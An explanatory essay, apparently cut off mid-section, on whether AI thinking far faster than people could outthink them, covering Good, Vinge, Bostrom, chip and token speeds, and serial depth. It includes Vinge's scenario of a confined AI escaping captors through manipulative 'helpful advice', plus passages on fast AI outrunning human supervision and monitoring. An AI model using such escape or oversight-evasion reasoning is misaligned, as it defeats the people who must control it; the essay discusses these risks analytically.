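# Whether machines that think far faster than people could also outthink them

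## The argument from speed

Electronic switches work millions of times faster than nerve cells. Some people have long argued from this gap that a machine could outthink people even if it thought badly. It could follow a long, wasteful or peculiar line of reasoning that no person would choose and still reach the answer first. People who study the dangers of advanced AI are interested in this argument because it seems to show that machines would have a large advantage, and it doesn't depend on an explanation of what a superior intelligence would consist of.

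Suppose a person solves a puzzle in ten steps of one minute each, finishing in ten minutes. A machine takes the same ten steps plus a thousand needless ones, but each of its steps is a million times faster and lasts 60 microseconds. It finishes in about 0.06 seconds. In general, if the person needs *n* steps and each machine step is *k* times faster, the machine finishes first whenever it needs fewer than *k* × *n* steps, which is ten million in this example.

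### Some terms

Neurons, or nerve cells, signal to other cells by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. The fastest fire only about a hundred times a second, whereas transistors, the tiny electronic switches that make up computer chips, can switch billions of times a second. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give these figures in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A chip's clock rate, the number of basic cycles it runs each second, is now a few billion. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Producing one token takes a great many cycles, so a chip's clock rate is not the rate at which the model running on it thinks.

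Speed can mean either latency or throughput, and the two are easy to confuse. Latency is how long a step takes before the next step that depends on it can begin. Throughput is the total work done in a given time, including work done in parallel. If a hundred clerks each need an hour to complete a form, their throughput is a hundred forms an hour. But if each form depends on the one before, they finish only one an hour, the same as a single clerk. Brains get high throughput from slow parts by running billions of them at once, while transistors' enormous lead is in latency. The speed-up factor is how many times faster a machine does a given piece of thinking than a person does, and it can differ from one piece of thinking to another.

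### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. The parts of a machine are far faster than neurons.
2. Speed in the parts carries over to speed in thinking.
3. A machine need not think as people do.
4. A wasteful or strange route, run fast enough, still beats a direct one.
5. Some of these routes reach answers that people would not reach.

Hardly anyone disputes that transistors are faster than neurons, but finding out what this implies for thinking requires timing actual AI systems and people on the same work, such as a proof, a program or a page of prose. Faster thinking also requires more computing power per second, which fast components alone do not provide. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in the brain. A computer could therefore do the same computation in a millionth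 of the time, the site says, but only if it applied a million times the computing power per second.

A machine need not think as people do, partly as a matter of definition. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "intelligence" for what a system can do, whatever the process inside it. In their supplement, under the heading *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they imagine an AI that does world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists and reaches its conclusions in a very different way. People might refuse to call it intelligent, but its effect on the world would be just as large. Whether present systems reason strangely is a hard empirical question. Many of them now write out a "chain of thought", a stream of intermediate text, before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how scientists' views of what the systems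 are doing when they produce this text have swung sharply back and forth. The evidence has to come from the insides of models and from finished machine solutions that contain moves no person would have made.

In the puzzle above, simple arithmetic shows that a wasteful route can still win, because the waste is fixed at a thousand steps. In many real problems, the waste grows with the size of the problem. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern describes the objection that many algorithms require so much more computation as problems grow that a problem only a few times larger becomes intractable, and a faster machine would soon reach the same limit as a slow one. Gwern thinks this does little to limit powerful AI, because the objection ignores additional resources and the outsized returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Judging between these views requires knowing how fast the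 number of extra steps grows and how many steps must be done in order.

The argument's last premise is its most dramatic and the one that general reasoning supports least. The evidence for it has to come from cases in which a machine found, by its own method, an answer that capable people had looked for and missed. Even then, a sceptic can ask whether people would have found the answer with a few more years.

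### From Good to Vinge

The argument usually starts with the British statistician Irving John Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design even better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

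Good did not think speed would be enough. He predicted that large computers would surely reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and that they would likely become perhaps a million times faster than the brain. But by Good's figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, all working at the same time. He inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts active at once. He added that neurons are unreliable and the brain may spend much of its activity on redundancy, so a machine made of dependable parts might need far fewer operations.

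A remark about chess in the same paper comes closer to the modern argument. In 1965 machines were faster and more accurate than human players at routine calculation but had less imagination. Good added that a large part of imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, because ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. A machine that only did routine work, but very fast, might therefore seem imaginative even to its own programmer.

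The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made speed central to the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that animals adapt to problems roughly at the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would, he argued, open a comparable gap above people. Vinge then questioned whether anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with a thin data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the captors, so they would have only minutes to notice anything.

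Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, and Vinge considered the difference profound. He doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would ever reach human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

### Bostrom's three forms

Most writers now use terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves with more minds or better organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far better at thinking. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, somewhat as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence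 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, reports Bostrom's estimate that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster.

Each form of superintelligence has its own "direct reach", the tasks at which it is especially good. Bostrom held that their "indirect reach" is the same, since any one of them could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could, for example, spend centuries of subjective time designing a better mind. This depends on the fast mind being able to design one at all.

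The reading-group summary also gives a reason to think that a fast mind can replace a crowd. One fast mind can do in sequence what a group does in parallel, without having to communicate or divide up the job. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups have the advantage of combining people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. That reply seems right if the system can vary its approach, but less so if it would keep making the same mistake. The summary offers no such conversion for quality, and says it is unclear what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would even mean.

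Yudkowsky and Soares give the boldest figures, claiming in their supplement that the laws of physics permit minds that think "tens of thousands (if not millions or billions) of times faster than humans". Their more careful estimate for existing hardware is 10,000 times human speed. Like Vinge and Bostrom, they distinguish speed from quality, and they say the figures don't include any improvement in how well an AI thinks.

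### A fast human mind as a lower bound

The inference behind these numbers does not depend on any particular design of AI. A human brain is a physical system that produces human thought, and nothing known in physics limits that kind of thought to the speed of nerve cells. So a system that thinks as a person does, only much faster, should be possible. Since builders could choose that design or any other, the best machine they could build must be at least as good as a sped-up human mind, whether or not anybody has found the best design.

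In this sense the fast human mind is a lower bound. Yudkowsky and Soares use the phrase more narrowly. They treat modern transistors as a lower bound on one aspect of what is physically possible, and say they are not predicting how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. There are also reasons to think the true limit lies well above the fast human mind. AISafety.info points out that humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked, and that evolution was subject to constraints that engineers are not, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal.

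The bound is weaker than it looks in two ways. It concerns what is possible, so it guarantees nothing about the systems companies build, which do not copy the brain and may be very fast at some kinds of thinking and poor at others. It also guarantees only more human thought, so an AI that met the bound exactly would be only a speed superintelligence.

### Sooner, or beyond us

Writers on the subject often conflate two conclusions, that AI will do what people do, only sooner, and that AI will do what people cannot. The first follows if machines think about as well as people and much faster. The second also requires that some machine reasoning lead to conclusions people would not reach. Yudkowsky and Soares use both. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, lists them as separate reasons why humanity might lose a conflict with a superintelligence: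 it could find strategies that no human can anticipate, and it could think thousands of times faster.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, set out to distinguish an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Wilks (2019), criticising Bostrom, found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. On this view, recognising patterns requires a large memory with a very efficient index, while enough parallel hardware can always supply more raw speed. Good, too, had thought that recall was what made human memory seem nearly magical. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, one measure of intelligence can rise to infinity while another does not, so very little can be concluded from a steep rise in a single measure.

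The line between the two conclusions is blurred because "cannot" has two meanings. An answer that takes ten thousand years of ordinary human thought is out of reach for any person, even though each step is within human ability. An answer may also be out of reach because it depends on ideas that people would not form however long they had. Speed helps with the first kind of answer, and much of the dispute is about whether it also helps with the second.

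Whether a machine is only faster than people or can also outthink them determines what a defence against catastrophic risk, the risk of civilisation-scale disasters, would look like. Speed alone is dangerous. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would force the world to handle a series of grand challenges far faster than human institutions are designed to, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that self-improving AI might push AI research to dangerous speeds even if the speed-up is only linear. But people can pause a machine that is only fast, read through its work afterwards, or use other fast machines to monitor it. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously review the memories, outputs and emails of more advanced systems.

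Those remedies are much less effective against a machine that can do things people cannot. A pause gives reviewers more time with a plan they may still fail to understand, and a watcher with human-level judgement may miss a danger that no human would recognise. Defenders also cannot prepare for methods that depend on science nobody has done yet.

A large enough head start can leave people just as helpless. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army owes its advantage to two more centuries of work, most of it by people no cleverer than the cavalrymen. At 10,000 times human speed, two centuries of thinking would take about a week. But research takes more than thinking. Kraus also objects that intelligence is not the same as power, because a machine with a winning plan might still need to get into a biology laboratory,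 and people can tighten security there.

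## How much faster machines think

Estimates of the speed-up factor range from about one to a billion, largely because people compare different things. Some divide a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate. Others divide the amount of text a language model writes per second by the amount a person could write or speak.

### Where a billion comes from

A one-gigahertz chip completes a billion cycles a second. Neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, typically fire a few times a second, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. If we round that down to once a second, the chip's rate is a billion (10^9) times the neuron's. The fastest neurons fire a hundred times a second, which lowers the ratio to ten million (10^7).

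The figure of a billion is based on how often a neuron fires rather than how long it takes to respond. A neuron that fires rarely can still respond quickly. People take about 0.3 seconds to react to something they see, and in that time signals pass through many neurons one after another, so each step must take far less than a second. A comparison of response times should therefore use the fast neuron, which gives a ratio of ten million.

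Even the figure of ten million is right only if one chip cycle does as much work as one neural spike. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations in series to do the work of one spike. At a billion operations a second, it would do the work of a million successive spikes each second. Dividing that by a neuron's hundred spikes a second gives their estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster.

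They defend the figure of a thousand by starting from a brain model they consider too simple. In it, each neuron is either firing or silent at any moment. Transistors record which neurons are firing, and fixed circuits work out which will fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but it probably couldn't do what a brain does, because real spikes vary in strength and rise and fall at different rates, and a device with fixed rules could not learn.

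Suppose a harder case, in which hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and must change state 1,000 times in a row for every spike, because the spike's strength depends on 999 interactions along its path and each affects the next. A transistor can flip ten million times in the hundredth of a second between two spikes of a fast neuron, enough for 10,000 of these sequences.

Yudkowsky and Soares call these assumptions very generous, and they probably are for the journey of a spike. But the figure of a thousand flips leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if this part needed well over a thousand flips in series, because biological computation tends to be much more parallel than serial. This is only a judgement, and they add that scientists do not agree on how many transistors it would take to simulate this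 computation. If simulating a spike took 100,000 operations in series, the speed-up would fall from 10,000 to 100.

### Erdil's objection

The AI researcher Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that the comparison is misleading. To support this, Erdil, writing when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, added up the delays inside graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most language models.

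At one gigahertz, a cycle lasts a nanosecond, but a GPU can't finish anything useful in that time because it first has to fetch numbers from memory. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, reaching the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and reaching the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. With all the delays included, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One big enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

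Producing a single token requires many of these multiplications, one after another. A typical large model had about 100 layers, each working on the output of the one before, with at least two multiplications per layer that had to happen in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model could write at most 50 tokens a second. It had to finish each token before starting the next, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. A GPU can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, which raises its total output but does not speed up any one user's response.

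Erdil also compared total computation. By one estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as an H100 chip, but uses 20 watts compared with the chip's 700. A leading model needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so hardware with the brain's capacity could in principle generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that language models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that it made more sense to compare throughput.

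In the discussion that followed, someone objected that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than a person. Erdil answered that "far faster" covered very different ratios. A person typing quickly produces perhaps one word a second, and a language model running at 50 tokens a second produces perhaps 20, which makes the model about 20 times faster. For multiplying 32-bit whole numbers, the ratio is ten billion or more. Any single figure for how much faster machines think would hide this difference between tasks.

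### Operations in series and dedicated circuits

Part of this objection doesn't apply to the estimate of 10,000, which is based on operations in series, while Erdil's comparison with the brain is based on total operations. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains thousands of logic gates but takes only a few clock cycles, because most of the gates work at once. If a neuron turned out to do far more computation than people think, a builder could add transistors to handle whatever part of it runs in parallel, and the delay would hardly change. That delay limits how fast a machine can solve a problem that needs many steps in series. One reply to Erdil argued that a chip could do roughly as many operations a second as a GPU of similar size, but with much lower latency, and that a model running on it could think drastically faster than a person.

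An engineer who works on AI chips estimated the brain's effective clock rate at about one kilohertz, or a thousand steps a second. In the brain, every connection between neurons has its own hardware, and all the connections work at the same time. An H100 has only about 560,000 multiplying units, which are shared among the billions of connections in a language model. The engineer calculated that if each of a model's 175 billion connections had its own multiplier running at the H100's clock rate, the model would be one to two million times faster than the brain. It would also need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100.

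Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit how fast such a machine could run. A chip with 10^15 multipliers, about one for each operation the brain does in a second, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about three microseconds to cross one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole chip could tick at most about 300,000 times a second, only 300 times faster than the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. About 10,000 separate chips, joined by optical links, could each run on a fast clock and pass results from layer to layer. That keeps the multipliers in use, but a token still has to go through all the layers in order, so slow links delay it much as a slow clock would.

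The engineer also said that one reason no such machine existed was that companies earn more from slower hardware that many users share. If one kilohertz is the right rate for the brain, Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate also shrinks, from a factor of 10,000 to 1,000, because a machine doing the work of a million serial steps a second would be 1,000 times faster than a brain doing a thousand.

### How companies got past 50 tokens a second

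Language models have since exceeded the limit of 50 tokens a second. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) keeps a log of fast language models, which by July 2024 included one with 70 billion parameters that the chip company Groq was serving at 330 tokens a second. Parameters, or "weights", are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Erdil's own figures also allow for higher speeds. The figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication assumes efficient use of the chip, but the minimum is 4.5 microseconds. At that minimum, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second if the weights arrived in time, though most of the chip would be idle.

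The hard part is getting the model's weights to the circuits that do the arithmetic in time. A GPU keeps the weights in separate memory chips and has to move them to those circuits for every token. According to Cerebras (2026), a company that sells an alternative, adding GPUs does not solve the problem because GPUs that share the work of one layer have to synchronise at the end of it. Each extra GPU increases the time spent synchronising and leaves less work for each chip, until more hardware makes the model slower. Cerebras instead makes one chip out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers normally cut many chips, and places 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 processing cores. When a model is too large for one wafer, each wafer holds some of the layers and passes only its results to the next.

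OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a programming model that runs on this hardware at more than 1,000 tokens a second. A little more than a week later, an OpenAI employee gave its speed as over 1,200. Some of the speed came from sacrificing quality, as Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. It could handle only text at launch. Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The full model drew a recognisable pelican on a bicycle, and Codex-Spark drew an orange duck merged with a bicycle.

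By August 2026 OpenAI no longer had to shrink a model to make it faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) offered GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company called its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens a second. According to Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chips run the fast version, it has the same weights and numerical precision as the ordinary one. OpenAI says it runs at up to 14 times the standard speed, which puts the standard speed at around 54 tokens a second. Erdil's figure therefore still describes ordinary service well, years after it stopped being a limit. Such speeds are not unusual. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, writes 78.1 tokens a second.

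Customers pay more to get output of the same quality faster. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists Ultrafast for the newer GPT-6.2 models at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. In February 2026, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran only 2.5 times faster.

Smaller models run faster still. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 chips based on technology the company obtained from Groq. In an outside test described in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it generated 3,431 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model. It reached 10,996 in Nvidia's own demonstration. The outside test sent the rack one request at a time, which gives each user the most speed but wastes the most capacity. Each chip has only about half a gigabyte of memory, so the 31-billion-parameter model needs around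 62 chips, and a very large model would need more than a thousand.

Cerebras has also raised its chip's clock rate. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that the company's newest machine uses essentially the old chip, now running at roughly 2.8 gigahertz instead of 1.4. The CS-4 generated more than 4,400 tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*. At that speed, each token still takes more than 600,000 clock cycles. Cerebras (2026) projects more than 1,000 tokens a second for models with over 10 trillion parameters, extrapolating from internal tests.

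The HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas, is the nearest anyone has come to the engineer's dedicated circuits. Taalas built the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the silicon, so the chip never has to fetch them. The company measured over 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Heise measured almost 16,000 on the company's public chatbot, and its article *AI inference cast in silicon* gives about 230 for the same model on an Nvidia H200 and 1,936 on Cerebras hardware.

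The chip gives up much flexibility and quality to reach those 17,000 tokens a second. The model dates from 2024 and has only 8 billion parameters, few enough to run, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi hobby computer. To fit it on one chip, Taalas stored each weight in only three or six bits, which the company admits makes the answers somewhat worse. Small adjustments to the model are possible, but a new model requires a new chip. The chipmaker AMD nevertheless agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) presents the deal as a gamble on whether any model will stay in use long enough to justify building a chip for it.

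Changing how a model generates text can also make it faster. Diffusion language models, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, start with a block of blanks, fill in many positions at once and refine the result over several passes, so they take fewer sequential steps. Using a free service, Willison received 2,409 tokens from DiffusionGemma in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second.

### Why a token is not a thought

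People speak English at around 150 words a minute, which is about 3.3 tokens a second. The table compares the speeds above with that rate.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of speaking rate | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 16 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | Scarce hardware, limited access |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 300 | Smaller model, text only |
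| 31-billion-parameter model on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,000 | Small model, one request at a time |
| gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | 1,300 | Mid-sized model |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | 5,100 | Small, old model fixed in silicon |

These multiples depend on the human activity chosen for comparison. The Taalas chip is nearly 13,000 times faster than Erdil's typist, who types one word a second.

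In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but act at only about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. They found similar rates for activities as different as reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. For comparison, a high-quality YouTube stream carries about 8 million bits a second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

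The measure counts only what changes the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder, for example, adds nothing because the text stays the same. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that for typing, researchers multiply the number of characters typed per second by the unpredictability of each one. English letters are easy to guess from context and carry only about one bit each, so a very fast typist at ten characters a second produces about 10 bits a second. Other estimates are somewhat higher. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the bottleneck in perception and behaviour at less than 50 bits a second, and *The restless brain* cites estimates of 100 or less for conscious awareness.

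A token is about four characters, so by the same reckoning it carries roughly four bits. A model writing 54 tokens a second would produce some 200 bits a second, about 20 times the human rate, and the Taalas chip would reach nearly 7,000 times the human rate. But most of what a reasoning model writes is intermediate working, which doesn't count. If a model writes 5,000 tokens before choosing one of five answers, the choice carries only a little over two bits. Even at 750 tokens a second, the model takes almost seven seconds to choose, which makes it slower than a typist by Zheng and Meister's measure. A person who spent an hour on the same question would score far lower still. The measure gives a sensible speed-up factor only when the person and the model do the same task.

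The amount of useful thinking in a token also varies between models, so token counts are an unreliable measure of how much a model thinks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work while writing 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The reverse is more common among the fastest systems, where a small model writes a lot of text but each token reflects little skill.

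Timing whole tasks avoids these problems and shows smaller gains. Ultrafast writes up to 14 times faster than the standard service, but Cerebras found that it finished professional tasks only 5.6 times faster at matched quality. Some of the time goes to reading the request, running tools such as other programs, and sending data over the network. If Ultrafast wrote 14 times faster throughout, these other activities took up about 12% of the standard service's time, and even instant writing would have made the tasks less than nine times faster.

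*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) describes a similar result for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that usually require a doctorate in the field to answer. Ultrafast generated text 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but finished the exam seven times as fast, taking 11 hours and 11 minutes against 78 hours and 27 minutes, or 16 seconds per question against 113. Both comparisons are between machines, and both come from the company selling the fast hardware. Measuring the speed-up over people would require timing human experts on the same questions.

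### One subjective year

The difference between 100 and 10,000 is easier to grasp as clock time. "Subjective year" here means the amount of thinking a person does in a year. The last two columns show how long a simple mental step that takes a person 0.1 seconds, such as recognising a word, would take the machine, and how far light would travel in that time.

| Speed-up factor | Real time for one subjective year | A 0.1-second step lasts | Light travels |
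|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 milliseconds | 3,000 km |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 1 millisecond | 300 km |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 100 microseconds | 30 km |
| 10,000 (10^4) | 53 minutes | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
| 1,000,000 (10^6) | 32 seconds | 100 nanoseconds | 30 m |
| 10,000,000 (10^7) | 3.2 seconds | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m |
| 1,000,000,000 (10^9) | 32 milliseconds | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm |

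Even a machine that thought only 100 times faster than a person could do a year's thinking in under four days. At 10,000 times faster, it would need about 53 minutes, and the people supervising it could at best read a summary afterwards. At a million times faster, it would need about half a minute, so a supervisor would miss most of a year's thinking in the time it takes to read this paragraph.

### Limits from light and power

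No signal travels faster than light, so the parts of a machine that work together on one mental step must be close enough to exchange signals before the step ends. The distances in the table are for one-way trips at the speed of light in empty space. They halve if a part must send a signal and get a reply within the step, and they shrink further in wires and optical fibres, where signals travel more slowly.

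If a machine thought a billion times faster than a person, each mental step would last 0.1 nanoseconds. Light travels 3 centimetres in that time, about the width of the Taalas chip, so a signal could barely cross the chip once, with no time for a reply. The clock is an even tighter limit. At 2.8 gigahertz one cycle lasts 0.36 nanoseconds, so the machine would have to finish more than three mental steps in every cycle. Chips resembling present ones therefore cannot speed up human-style thinking a billionfold.

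At a speedup of a million, a mental step that takes a person a tenth of a second would last 100 nanoseconds. Light covers 30 metres in that time, so the speed of light would allow a machine the size of a large room. Present links between chips are too slow, though. A signal takes about 350 nanoseconds to pass from one chip to another in the Groq 3 LPX, according to Tom's Hardware, so a mind running at this speed would have to fit on one chip or use much faster links. There would also be little time for computation. At the engineer's figure of one kilohertz, the brain fits up to 100 smaller steps in series into a tenth of a second. Speeding those up a million times leaves one nanosecond for each, which is a single cycle at one gigahertz.

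At 10,000 times human speed, the step lasts 10 microseconds. Light travels 3 kilometres in that time, far enough to cross a large data centre. Signals between wafers in the newest Cerebras system take about 2 microseconds, so a step could include five such trips if the wafers' own computation took no time. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate is therefore physically possible, though reaching it would strain the best links of 2026.

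Electricity is another limit, because the computing power a mind needs grows in proportion to its speed. On Erdil's figures, one H100 chip has roughly the computing power of one brain and draws 700 watts. A brain-sized mind at 10,000 times human speed would then need 10,000 of these chips and 7 megawatts. At a million times human speed it would need 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station, and at a billion times, about a fifth of the world's electricity. These numbers could be far too high, since the estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain and newer chips do more work per watt. Whoever owns the hardware would still have to choose between running one fast mind and many slower ones. The 10,000 chips that could run one mind at 10,000 times human speed, if they could work together quickly enough, could instead run 10,000 minds at human speed, which is much easier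 to set up.

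## What long chains of steps make possible

Ten thousand minds at human speed do as much thinking per second as one mind 10,000 times faster, but they cannot always replace it. When every step of a job needs the result of the one before, ten thousand minds finish no sooner than one of them would alone. The number of steps that must be done one after another is the job's serial depth, and it limits how far adding more minds can make up for their slowness.

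### The hundred-step constraint

In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that slow neurons rule out many theories of how the mind works. Feldman (1986) wrote in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that people react within a few hundred milliseconds in many tasks, only about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. So when the brain recognises a word or a chair, it has time for about 100 steps in series. A conventional computer program, which carries out stored instructions one at a time, would need many more. Feldman had already called this small number of steps the most obvious limit that biology sets on theories of thought in *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984).

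The brain compensates by working in parallel, but it would quickly run out of neurons if it used them wastefully. Feldman counted 10^11 neurons, with some 10^4 connections each. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain, so having a separate neuron for every possible line between two points on the retina would require 10^12 neurons, ten times as many as the brain has.

The constraint applies only to quick judgements. At the same pace, an hour of thought allows about a million neural steps. Few of those go into a single unbroken chain, because people can hold only a handful of intermediate results in mind.

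Pen and paper help people carry out long chains of steps. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications and a long addition. Hardly anyone can do this mentally, but a schoolchild with a pencil can do it in several minutes, because each written digit stays on the page until the child needs it. Each step is still a quick judgement, but with paper the child can combine hundreds of them.

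### Depth and width

Some jobs that look serial can be done mostly in parallel. One clerk adding up 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 clerks, each can add one pair, then half of them can add pairs of the results, and so on until they reach the total in ten rounds. The number of additions is the same, but the depth, meaning the number of steps that must happen in sequence, drops from 1,023 to 10.

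Computer scientists make this precise with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates, each of which takes in ones and zeros and outputs a single one or zero. The circuit's size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures the time the work takes if every gate acts as soon as its inputs arrive. In the three classes of problem that matter here, *n* is the length of the input, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

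- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a constant depth, however long the input. Besides the usual AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use majority gates, which put out a one if more than half their inputs are ones.
- **TC** lets the depth grow, but only as a fixed power of the logarithm of *n*. For an input of a million items the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20 and its square about 400.
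- **P** contains the problems that a single computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, with no limit on how many of those steps must happen in order.

TC0 is contained in TC, which is contained in P. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not. The paper hypothesizes that many important AI tasks, including reasoning and decision-making, are inherently serial, and that models will therefore need more sequential steps, not just more parallel hardware.

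They introduce the idea with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, so several people can share the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of steps. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the pile. This is only an illustration, because a nine-by-nine grid has a fixed size and the classes describe how depth grows with the size of a problem.

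### Rule 110

A better example for the theory is Rule 110, a very simple system that produces rows of ones and zeros. Each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The cell becomes a one if it or its right-hand neighbour was a one, unless all three cells were ones, in which case it becomes a zero. Starting from a single one, the first seven rows are:

```
      1
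     11
    111
   1101
  11111
 110001
1110011
```

Suppose someone wants the value of one cell in the millionth row. A crowd with one person per cell can work out a whole row in one step, much faster than one person doing the cells in turn. But nobody can start a row until the row above is ready, so the crowd still needs about a million steps, however many people are added.

Some rules of this type have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes a one if exactly one of its two neighbours was a one. The same rule works over long distances, so a cell's value 1,024 rows later depends only on the cells 1,024 places to its left and right. Such jumps exist for every power of two, and seven of them reach the millionth row.

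Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110, and there is good reason to doubt one exists. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so a general shortcut for it would also work for every program that finishes in polynomial time. Theorists call problems like this P-complete. A fast parallel method for any of them would give one for every problem in P.

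With extra hardware, a machine can still skip a few rows. A cell's value ten rows later depends on 21 cells, so a machine could jump ten rows at a time using a table of 2^21 entries, about two million. But doubling the jump to 20 rows would require about two trillion entries, a million times as many.

Physical systems can be just as hard to predict. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another could in principle imitate any computer. Liu and colleagues infer that, in general, predicting colliding bodies accurately requires working step by step.

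### What writing adds to a language model

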